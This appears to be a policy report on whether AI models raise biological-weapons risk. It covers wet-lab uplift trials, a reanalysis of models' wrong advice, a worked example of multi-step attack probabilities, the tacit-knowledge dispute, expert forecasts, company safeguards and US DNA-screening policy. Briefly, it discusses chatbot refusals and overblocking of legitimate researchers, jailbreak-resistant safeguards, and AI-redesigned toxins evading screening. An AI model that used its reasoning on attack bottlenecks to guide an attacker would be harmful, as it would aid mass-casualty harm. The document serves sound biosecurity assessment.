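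A statistical model combining all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, where a value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance. The team chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that completion rates were low, so the estimate is more useful as a reason to run another trial than as a measurement of AI's effect. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* fairly describes the result as a positive trend that is not statistically significant.

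Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful source, perhaps because a video can show a movement that is hard to describe. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. But those who used the models more were not detectably better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

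The trial was easier than an attacker's task in some ways, because participants didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, because they couldn't ask a friend for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. Officials therefore can't use it to estimate how likely a novice is to make a weapon, with or without AI.

### The wrong advice in the transcripts

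Active Site kept the participants' conversations with the models, and SecureBio and RAND used them to investigate why AI had helped so little. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice.

They concentrated on the DNA assembly task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and the right method for joining them. This part needs only a computer, so a good AI model should be able to help with it.

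According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones, but only 12 completed the task. Most of the group therefore seemed to know what to do but lack the practical skill to do it.

The laboratory notebooks showed that many people had requested several pieces of DNA that happened to include the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked each person's final attempt and found that 27 had used a wrong combination. Another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. That left 29 people, rather than 56, who could have succeeded in the laboratory.

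| | Original count | After checking the notebooks |
|---|---|---|
| People whose choices could have worked | 56 | 29 |
| People who succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate at the bench | 21% | 41% |

Hands-on skill was still a serious obstacle, since more than half of those 29 people failed. But it was a smaller obstacle than the first count suggested, and the models' mistakes had stopped many participants before their skill was properly tested. Months earlier, Joe Torres of Active Site had told a reporter that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

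DNA assembly was also the only one of the 22 steps in which the AI group fell behind, at the final stage of completing the task. This fits the explanation that bad advice cancelled out some of the help.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. If better advice had led all 60 people who requested materials to a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12.

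That figure is probably too high. The 29 who chose correctly despite poor advice may have been more careful than the others, and more careful people may also be better at lab work. The internet group might have made similar mistakes, so correcting the AI group's count alone doesn't give a new estimate of uplift. A participant who assembled the DNA still had to produce the virus to finish the core tasks.

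The reanalysis therefore gives a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but it does not measure that uplift. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the trial with novices using 2026 models. Until then, officials who cite the 2025 result as evidence about current models are assuming that correct advice would have made no difference.

There is a separate dispute over how much of the remaining difficulty comes from tacit knowledge. In the trial, Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it.

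### Trials in which AI did help

The benefit of AI has been much clearer for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from the AI company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks related to biosecurity. Novices with AI models were roughly four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

The novices with AI beat trained experts on several of the tests, according to Scale AI. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, novices with AI scored 28% and experts 22%, Hindustan Times reports.

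But most of the novices' answers were still wrong. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, puts average accuracy across the study at about 5% without AI and 17% with it. The criticism is fair, though the uplift is real, because the novices with AI learned something that the internet alone didn't provide. Anyone who took "four times as accurate" to mean "competent" would be badly misled.

Models that took the virology test without a human scored higher than the novices who had AI help. So the novices got only part of the help the models could have given, perhaps because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Testing the model alone would have overstated how much it helped these users. The gap between the models' scores and those of people using them may narrow as people get used to working with AI, even if the models stay the same.

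In Anthropic's own trials, experts did better with AI help. In 2025, biologists with doctoral-level training who used Claude Opus 4.5 did almost twice as well on a written task about reconstructing a virus as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of 33 people, those with AI averaged 64% of the available marks for their plans, compared with 37% for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but none of the plans was fully workable.

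Both trials asked people to write plans, yet Anthropic's result looks like the opposite of RAND's. Better models probably explain much of the difference, because the chatbots RAND tested were nearly three years older than the models of 2026. The trials also differed in participants and scoring, and RAND's teams lost time to chatbot refusals.

Trained biologists don't necessarily do better with AI. In a 2025 study by Kevin Esvelt, biologists tried to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard, and those with AI did slightly worse, though the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the biologists using AI believed false statements from the models. Biologists can usually catch mistakes in their own speciality, but these were working outside it.

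The contrast between Zhang's novices and Active Site's is easier to explain, because the two groups were tested differently. In a computer-based test, a person can turn a model's correct reply into a correct answer within minutes, and each question earns separate credit. Laboratory work involves many steps over several days, and one mistake can ruin all of them. Active Site's main measure also gave no credit to anyone who completed only two of the three core tasks. A model could therefore help a little with every step and most people could still fail to complete all three tasks.

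The two studies are therefore compatible. Active Site's trial better shows how much AI helps complete beginners, while the planning trials with experts are more informative about attackers who can already do the laboratory work.

### What a better trial would take

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), which employs one of the trial's senior authors. METR also estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost about $0.4 million and another well-known set of biology questions $2.9 million. Cost is therefore less of an obstacle to such trials than people might assume, especially if AI companies share it. The time a trial takes is a bigger problem because the models change so quickly.

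Repeating the trial with more people would be expensive. If 6.6% of the internet group finished, as in 2025, researchers would need more than 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. This would cost about $8 million at the same cost per person. With a task that half the internet group could complete, they would need about 90 people in each group to detect a rise to 70%.

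An easier task is less like making a weapon, so researchers could use a moderately difficult task as the main measure and also give participants more than eight weeks to attempt a harder one. They should also record each step and check the advice participants receive during the trial, rather than afterwards as Rodriguez and colleagues had to. A third group using AI models from a year earlier would show what the newest models add.

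Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* gives officials a starting point for deciding in advance how large an uplift would matter. Its forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold uplift. This is an opinion about a trial nobody has run, and the group had overestimated how many of Active Site's participants would finish. But others can challenge the figure before the next results arrive.

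METR thinks researchers can now run such trials faster without making them less rigorous, since Active Site has worked out many of the practical details. It is still difficult to teach novices to get the best from each new model, and to find the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of conversation. Public wet-lab trials have mostly tested beginners. A harmless trial with people who have some laboratory training would show whether they recognise bad answers better than beginners do.

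## Turning the evidence into a risk judgement

The evidence available in late 2026 on how much AI raises the risk of a biological attack seems to conflict. The best models outscore expert virologists on written tests, but in the largest laboratory trial, AI gave beginners no detectable help on the main measure. Someone has to combine such results with intelligence reports and company logs to reach a single judgement, usually before better evidence arrives.

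### Combining evidence that disagrees

Much of the disagreement disappears once an assessor writes down what each kind of evidence measures.

| Evidence | What it measures | Whom it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written tests | What a model knows | Anyone able to use the answers | No laboratory work |
| Active Site's trial | Whether people finish laboratory tasks | Beginners | Models from mid-2025; very few finishers |
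| Anthropic's planning trials | Whether people write better plans | Trained biologists | Nobody carried out the plans |
| Company logs | What customers ask for | One company's customers | Intent is unclear |
| Intelligence reports | Who wants a weapon and what has stopped them | Known groups and states | Missing or unreliable sources |

High test scores are compatible with poor results in the laboratory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of experts, finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of relevant knowledge, but that it is still very uncertain how much they raise the overall risk.

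The risk is better thought of as the number of attempted attacks, multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds, multiplied by the harm a successful attack would do. Intelligence mostly helps estimate the number of attempts, while tests and trials help estimate the chance of success. Averaging such results would make no sense, because good evidence on one factor can't make up for ignorance of another. For example, even a perfect trial with novices would not show how many novices want to carry out an attack.

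When two sources disagree about the same thing, the assessor has to ask how large an effect each could have detected, how old the tested models were and whether the sources are independent. By those standards, Active Site's main result offers little reassurance about the models of 2026. The Iraq intelligence failure showed that ten reports from one informant should count as one.

Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable warned against assuming either that an impressive chatbot answer means real-world capability or that whatever stops attackers today will keep stopping them.

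### A five-step example

Suppose an attack takes five steps, and the attacker has some chance of completing each one. The numbers below are invented, and the steps don't stand for anything in particular.

| Step | Without AI | AI helps with step 1 | AI helps with step 3 | AI helps with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
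| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **All five** | **0.25%** | **0.45%** | **0.75%** | **1.35%** |

Multiplying the five figures gives the overall chance. Without AI, it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or one attempt in 400.

Help with step 3 raises the overall chance of success more than help with step 1, even though it adds only 20 percentage points to its step rather than 40. Raising step 3 from 0.1 to 0.3 triples the overall chance, while raising step 1 from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by 1.8. Help with both multiplies it by 5.4, although more than 98 attempts in 100 still fail.

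Step 3 is the bottleneck. Even if AI made the other four steps certain, the attacker would still fail nine times in ten. Making step 1 certain could at most double the overall chance of success, while making step 3 certain could raise it tenfold. A tester who can run only one trial should therefore usually study the step that attackers are least likely to complete. Knowing where real attackers have failed helps to identify that step.

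Defenders have more freedom because they can choose the step that is easiest to obstruct. A safeguard that halves the chance of completing any one step also halves the chance of completing them all.

### Linked steps and repeated attempts

Multiplying the figures works only if each one is the chance of success for someone who has already completed the earlier steps. If the same skill helps with several steps, an assessor who estimates each step separately will get an overall chance that is too low. For example, if everyone who can complete step 3 can also complete step 2, one attacker in ten gets through both instead of one in fifty, and the overall chance without AI is 1.25% rather than 0.25%. AI could also make success at one step more likely to go with success at the others, because one capable model may help with every step.

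The example also allows only one try at each step. With three independent tries at step 3, an attacker would have a 27% chance of completing it instead of 10%, and the overall chance would rise to 0.68%.

The number of attackers matters too. If ten groups each make one attempt with a 0.25% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 2.5%. Suppose AI encourages ten more groups to try, without making any of them more competent. The chance nearly doubles, to 4.9%, and no test of the model would reveal the increase, because no group's ability has changed. If AI also raises each group's chance to 1.35%, the total reaches about 24%. An attacker can also try several times, and the authorities have to stop every attempt. RAND researchers had repeated attempts in mind when they concluded that attackers have a significant advantage, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

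Nobody knows the real figures. If the true chance at each step could be anything from half the estimate to double it, the overall chance could be anywhere from 0.008% to 8%. That range is too wide to support a precise percentage in a briefing for a minister. The intelligence agencies' scale of likelihood also has no term for 0.25%, since its lowest category starts at 1%. The arithmetic is still useful for comparing steps and deciding what to test next.

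### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* explains that AI matters a great deal if the bottleneck is finding information, but less if it is physical work that depends on feel, judgement and years of practice.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, the working paper behind their RAND essay, that other assessors wrongly assume nobody can make a biological weapon without tacit knowledge. They also argue that these assessors rely on tests that overlook how AI can help both beginners and people who already have skills.

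Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built and detonated a bomb in 2011. He had no formal training in chemistry but managed a series of complicated procedures, which they think were harder than much of the laboratory work done with animal viruses. They also point to past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, and conclude that text can convey such work.

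They drew up a list of "elements of success" from these cases, the parts of a technical project that a model can describe in words. They then held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that all three gave accurate guidance for reconstructing live poliovirus.

The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes teach himself difficult technical work. But it is a single success, and nobody knows how many would-be bombers failed with similar instructions. Explosives also aren't alive, so they don't pose the same problems of contamination and survival as a biological agent. The conversations are good evidence of the models' knowledge, but they don't show that a beginner could have followed the advice.

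Harvard's Belfer Center shares Brent and McKelvey's concern. It considers lower barriers the most immediate danger from AI in biology, partly because models can help users "substitute for previously tacit knowledge".

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a professor at George Mason University who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programmes, disagrees. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she notes that people have said since the 1980s that each new technology would make biological weapons easy to develop.

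Her best example is the Soviet anthrax weapon. Scientists at a Russian institute designed it and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, but the factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after a team of the designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the site then took three more years of experiments, and the final product differed from the original. A Soviet smallpox weapon ran into similar problems when production moved to another site.

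Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also thinks Brent and McKelvey's side defines tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it is personal, and a skilled worker may not know that a particular habit matters. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation runs its work. A weapons programme also has to connect many stages that need different skills, and having to hide from the authorities makes learning harder.

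The Stepnogorsk case is strong evidence that written instructions are not enough, because even trained staff with samples could not make them work. It is weaker evidence about AI. A chatbot can respond to a description of what went wrong, which is a little closer to having the designers' help than reading a document is. The factory was also working on an industrial scale, which not every attacker would need.

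She replies that a beginner can't tell when the chatbot is wrong. In *Bio hazards* (2026), a magazine article, she calls this a basic problem with uplift, since the people who most need a model's help are the least able to spot its bad advice. The problem will shrink if models make fewer mistakes, because users don't need to check advice that is nearly always right. But good advice still wouldn't give a beginner hands-on skill or a team that works well together.

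Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, also thinks today's chatbots add little risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the chatbots of its time did not meaningfully help an attacker who already had the internet. That finding is two years old and shouldn't be applied to current models without new evidence. The paper also noted that nobody had worked out in detail how better access to information leads to actual harm, which is still true.

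Both sides have made claims that researchers could test without making anything dangerous.

| What to study | A result that would favour Brent and McKelvey | A result that would favour Ben Ouagrham-Gormley |
|---|---|---|
| Active Site's trial, repeated with current models | Many more beginners finish the core tasks | The advice improves, but few more people finish |
| A long, harmless project with several connected stages | People with AI get from one stage to the next | They complete single stages but can't connect them |
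| Moving a harmless procedure to a new laboratory | Staff with instructions and AI get it working alone | They need a visit from people who have done it |
| Past weapons programmes that failed | They lacked information | They had the information but lacked skill or organisation |

The evidence so far is mixed. Many of Active Site's beginners learned cell culture without a teacher, which supports Brent and McKelvey's view. But very few finished all the core tasks, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would expect when people have to combine several skills.

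Her argument is stronger than Brent and McKelvey's on complete weapons programmes but weaker on individual tasks. They may also have different attackers in mind from hers. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* points out that AI's usefulness varies with the stage of the work and with how well an attacker can absorb new knowledge. Brent and McKelvey's account fits a trained biologist stuck on one procedure much better than a beginner starting from nothing. *Bio hazards* reports that Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is particularly worried about people with some expertise.

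### The 2025 forecasting survey

Another way to combine evidence is to ask many informed people to estimate the risk numerically. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published the largest survey yet of expert views on chatbots and biological weapons, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It covered 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments. More than three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

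They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming AI had reached certain abilities.

| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
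| The same, with safeguards in place | 0.4% |

A constant annual risk of 0.3% would amount to about 3% over a decade, and one of 1.5% to about 14%. The generalists gave similar answers.

The safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk, but they would require companies to keep their leading models closed and protect them against jailbreaks. They would also require a law making sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen their customers and orders. Neither requirement was met in 2026.

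Most of the experts did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. But SecureBio and the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had matched them by April 2025, within months of the survey. If the forecasts are taken literally, the median expert's estimate should then have risen to 1.5%.

There are good reasons not to take it so literally. Someone who imagines AI beating top virologists in the 2030s may also imagine that AI in general will be much better by then and much more widely used in laboratories. The ability may matter less when it arrives early, without these other changes. Most forecasters in the institute's later study also lowered their estimates slightly after seeing Active Site's results.

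The figure of 100,000 deaths is also about 700 times lower than RAND's threshold of ten times COVID-19, so an official can't use the survey to estimate the risk of the disasters RAND studied. A "human-caused" epidemic might also start with a laboratory accident. The experts had presumably read many of the same studies as everyone else, so their estimates summarise existing evidence. Adding them to the tests and trials as further evidence would count some of it twice.

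The survey's most useful result is probably the comparison between the rows, because the experts could be right that safeguards would make a large difference even if every number they gave is wrong.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions without proof

There may never be proof that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Developing parts of a weapon to prove this would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Bio hazards*. Harmless trials are slow. Four new leading models with better biological abilities appeared in the six months Active Site took to publish its results.

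AI companies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they must add safeguards. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, under a standard it calls AI Safety Level 3, although it had not shown that the model crossed this threshold. Anthropic called this a "precautionary decision", because the model's improved test results meant the company could no longer confidently rule out the danger. The safeguards included measures to stop the model from helping with weapons and tighter security against theft of the model.

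Anthropic had in effect reversed the burden of proof. A poor test score had been enough to justify lighter safeguards for a weaker model, but to justify them for Opus 4, the company would have needed evidence that the model was safe, and its evidence wasn't good enough.

Easy tests may have made that evidence harder to get. The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models were approaching perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of relevant biology. An easy test can rule out a danger if the model scores low, but it can't establish that the danger exists. As models improve, a company that relies on such tests will eventually be unable to rule out any danger, even if its model isn't dangerous.

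OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Under its rules, a model is "High" if it gives novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Using a fixed baseline is sensible because it counts the combined effect of many small improvements.

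Google also strengthened its precautions that year. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, compared four developers and found that all of them had said their most powerful models might have dangerous biological abilities. OpenAI and especially Anthropic published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, while Google DeepMind gave almost no information and Elon Musk's xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them.

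Once a company admits that its model may be dangerous, its risk estimate depends heavily on the model's safeguards. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's approach, reports that the company thought a 2026 model, Claude Mythos Preview, had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. Yet Anthropic called the risk of catastrophe from such weapons "very low but not negligible". Both can be true because the threshold concerns what the model can do, while the risk also depends on filters, access controls and how many people want to misuse it.

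Officials should therefore check that the safeguards are running. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its filters against biological weapons had not covered the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. The number of chats is not evidence of misuse, but anyone who assumed in those months that the filters covered all of Anthropic's users was wrong.

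### What caution costs researchers

Precautions mostly affect people who mean no harm. Suppose a million people use a model for biology and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that stops nine of the ten and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else would block about 10,000 legitimate users. Some of them might be working on vaccines, and some might switch to an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to regulations that start from worst-case scenarios instead of data. She would rather have the National Academies or the National Institutes of Health observe scientists who use AI in their experiments, to learn what it can do and where it fails. That would be worth doing whatever companies decide, though the results would apply more to experts than to novices.

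Her objection is weaker against a company's filters than against a law, because a company can change a filter in days. Anthropic revised the biology limits on its most powerful model in August 2026, after researchers complained about them. According to the trade news site Forkast, the company kept blocking dangerous requests, allowed harmless ones and planned a controlled route for those in between.

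The change was reasonable because a filter that blocks ordinary biology does little for security, while vetted access lets a company consider who is asking as well as what they ask. But vetting is hardest in the middle category, where a professional scientist with a real laboratory may be working for a weapons programme. A month later, Anthropic published its five cases of scientists doing possible weapons work. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company had chosen to block them instead of waiting for certainty about their purpose. That choice would have hindered any of them who were developing treatments.

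Officials will find it hard to weigh these drawbacks against the benefits, because researchers complain when a filter blocks them but an attacker who gives up doesn't tell anyone. The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether a safeguard is worthwhile. Caution is easiest to defend when a company can undo it later, as it can with a filter on a closed model. A company can't undo the release of an open-weight model, so the argument for delaying that release is stronger.

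### SecureBio's review of Anthropic's risk report

A company that sets its own threshold, runs its own tests and judges its own product has a reason to be lenient. In 2026 Anthropic let SecureBio check one such judgement, the chemical and biological part of its February *Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6. Andrew Liu reviewed the unredacted text for SecureBio. SecureBio called its review the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*.

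In a review of this kind, an outsider sees the private data behind the company's judgement, asks follow-up questions and publishes a conclusion about the risk. This keeps the dangerous details private, but readers have to trust the reviewer. SecureBio knows the subject well, but it designs tests that Anthropic uses and needs AI companies' cooperation for much of its work. A reviewer who only reads the company's evidence also can't make up for a test the company never ran.

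METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers a different part of the same February report, on the danger of AI automating research. Anthropic had called that risk very low. METR accepted this conclusion on other grounds but found that the report did not adequately support it. Officials should ask an outside reviewer about both the conclusion and the argument for it, since a company that reaches the right answer with a poor argument may get the next answer wrong.

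Anthropic did not arrange a similar check of biological risk before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 later in the year, as far as its published documents show. By then, Anthropic already assumed that the model could help people with basic training make known weapons. It faced the harder question of whether the model could also replace the rare experts needed to design a new one, and decided that it could not.

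*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment based only on public information, agreed that this was probably right but found the evidence thin. Much of it was the opinion of experts, possibly fewer than ten, only three of whom had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. The reviewers also questioned the RNA design task on which the model had matched the best human participants. They estimated that the participants had received two to ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with more. They could not settle this from public documents, but a reviewer with SecureBio's level of access could have asked Anthropic to rerun the test.

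## How assessments have shaped policy

It is hard to tell whether officials act differently because of the risk assessments they request. The United States has changed its policy on AI and biology several times since 2023. Some changes followed an assessment closely, while others had more to do with COVID-19, computer hacking or a new president.

### How to recognise influence

An assessment probably influenced a decision if officials cited it, experts who worked on it took part in the decision, it arrived in time to inform the decision, and officials would have decided differently without it. The last condition is the hardest to check but matters most, because officials often cite studies that support what they already wanted to do, and experts may attend meetings without influencing the outcome.

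Close timing and a researcher's past government work are some of the easier signs of influence to find, but they can mislead. RAND's study of August 2026 could at most have affected the details of the White House's new rules on synthetic DNA, because Trump had ordered those rules in May 2025. The White House issued them 11 weeks after Steph Guerra's team at RAND recommended wider screening of biological products. Guerra also told RAND that she had worked in the White House science office, which had written the previous rules.

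The table traces four decisions on biology back to the assessments that seem to lie behind them.

| Decision | Assessments | Who took them to officials | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's AI order, October 2023 | Early tests of what chatbots know | Casagrande, RAND staff and AI companies | About six months from Casagrande's briefing |
| Screening framework, April 2024 | Older worries about made-to-order DNA, and the chatbot tests | White House science staff | Six months from Biden's order |
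| White House biosecurity effort, August 2026 | OpenAI's tests of its own models | OpenAI | Between weeks and a year, depending on which briefing mattered |
| Screening policy, November 2026 | The same worries, and tests of screening software | Biosecurity groups, DNA suppliers and AI companies | 18 months from Trump's order |

### Biden's October 2023 order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on October 30, 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their safety tests and security. This requirement applied to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing, and the threshold was 1,000 times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also gave the White House science office 180 days to write a framework for synthesis screening, which agencies would then make a condition of research funding.

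President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for two more assessments. It gave Homeland Security 180 days to report on how people might misuse AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it required the Pentagon to commission the National Academies' study of AI and biosecurity.

Casagrande's briefing passes the tests of participation and timing. He had shown officials a chatbot's recipe alongside DNA from a commercial supplier, and six months later Biden signed an order covering both AI models and DNA suppliers. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also warned senators about biological risks from AI in July, and RAND staff had a disputed part in drafting the order. Biden would probably have signed some order on AI without any of them, because ChatGPT had already made the subject urgent, though with fewer such warnings he might well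 have included much less on biology.

NTI's published report on AI and biotechnology came too late to have influenced Biden's executive order on AI, because NTI launched it in London on the day he signed the order. NTI's vice president, Jaime Yassif, told the audience at the launch that the order encouraged her, according to Science|Business' *US launches new controls to guard against AI*. NTI's staff could still have shared their ideas with officials before the report came out.

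Biden issued his executive order before anyone had published a controlled trial. The first two, from RAND and OpenAI, appeared three months later and found no significant benefit from chatbots. Biden kept the order's biological provisions and had little reason to withdraw them, because most required companies and agencies to collect information, which is a sensible response to a danger nobody has measured.

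### Homeland Security's report and the end of the order

Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction finished its report in April 2024, on schedule. The office concluded that AI could lower the barriers for attackers at every skill level, and that weaknesses in US biological and chemical security rules could increase the danger. This was a broad judgement about what might happen, and the office did not measure how much AI would help attackers.

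In October 2024, Biden gave Homeland Security several duties in his national security memorandum on AI, such as supplying threat information for classified tests. The department's earlier report may have helped it win its part in the testing. Biden would have issued the memorandum without the report, though, because he had already called for one in his 2023 order.

The National Academies study requested in Biden's order came out in March 2025, about 17 months after the order and two months after Trump revoked it on his first day in office. Officials who commission a study that will take more than a year should perhaps arrange for early findings, especially if there will be an election before it is finished.

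Trump had promised during his campaign to repeal the order, which his party's platform described as hindering innovation. No new finding about biology explains why he revoked it. The revocation ended the reporting requirement for biological models, but the screening framework stayed in place because the science office had issued it separately.

### Synthesis screening before the 2025 order

Concern about synthetic DNA began long before AI chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically. Companies began taking precautions, and the government added guidance over time in response to events. The guidance was voluntary until 2024.

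The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on April 29, 2024. Officials announcing it cited Biden's AI order and presented the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI. Concern about AI gave officials a deadline and led them to make earlier advice a condition of federal funding.

Under the framework, researchers with federal life sciences funding could buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed the rules, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS preparedness office. The same applied to benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) told suppliers they could choose their own screening software. Researchers without federal money, and the suppliers who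 served them, had no obligations. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* points out that the government only encouraged wider use of the framework among them.

The funding condition was due to take effect on April 26, 2025. On May 5, Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

He did so in an order mainly about "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study them. The administration believes that such research in China caused the COVID-19 pandemic. The CIA had judged in January 2025, before the order, that a research-related origin was more likely, though with low confidence. But Trump had blamed a Chinese laboratory since 2020 and would probably have signed a similar order whatever the CIA concluded.

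### The AI Action Plan

Trump published his AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, 11 days before the screening deadline. It contains three main tasks on biological risk:

- Institutions with federal research funding must use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and agencies must enforce this rather than accept suppliers' word.
- The White House science office must bring government and industry together to work out how suppliers can share information about suspicious customers.
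- CAISI must build and update tests of AI models for national security risks, together with security agencies and research institutions.

The companies' warnings probably helped to keep biology in a plan that was otherwise mostly about removing obstacles to AI. The timing fits, because OpenAI was telling officials about its models' growing biological ability that summer. It is harder to show that the warnings led to any particular task in the plan, since Trump had already ordered a stronger screening policy in May and CAISI was already responsible for testing.

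### A deadline missed by 15 months

The August 3, 2025 deadline passed without a new policy. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service, which works for members of Congress, still could not establish whether the framework had a replacement. In August 2026, a White House official told The Washington Post that the administration was strengthening the old policy, which the official considered technically limited.

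Suppliers could not easily tell which rules applied. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, the administration scrapped Biden's framework. Yet in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, the lawyer Ashwin Ram (2026) warned on October 2 that a stricter stage of the framework was due in 11 days. Suppliers would have to catch sequences that do something dangerous, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. Officials had promised guidance on how to do this but had not issued it.

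Policy was slow to respond to new evidence. Microsoft's researchers published their finding that AI-redesigned toxins could get past screening software in October 2025, and the White House took more than a year to act.

An open letter followed in June 2026. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports that biologists, security experts and former White House officials asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed. The Congressional Research Service noted that the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers and not on AI developers, so the three heads gave up little by signing.

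Many suppliers also want a rule requiring screening. Jason Gammack, who heads one of them, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away. A competitor that skips it may win the business. When the companies that would pay for screening ask for a rule, officials have good reason to believe that voluntary screening isn't enough.

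### The November 2026 screening policy

The White House issued the replacement framework on November 5, 2026, 15 months late. Officials will phase it in, and it takes full effect in October 2027, four years after Biden first ordered a framework.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Researchers and institutions with federal life sciences funding | The same, including those who receive the money through another institution |
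| How suppliers qualify | Mostly by stating that they follow the rules | By certification, using screening that NIST has verified |
| Benchtop synthesisers | Rules on selling them | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
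| Penalties | Weak enforcement | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |

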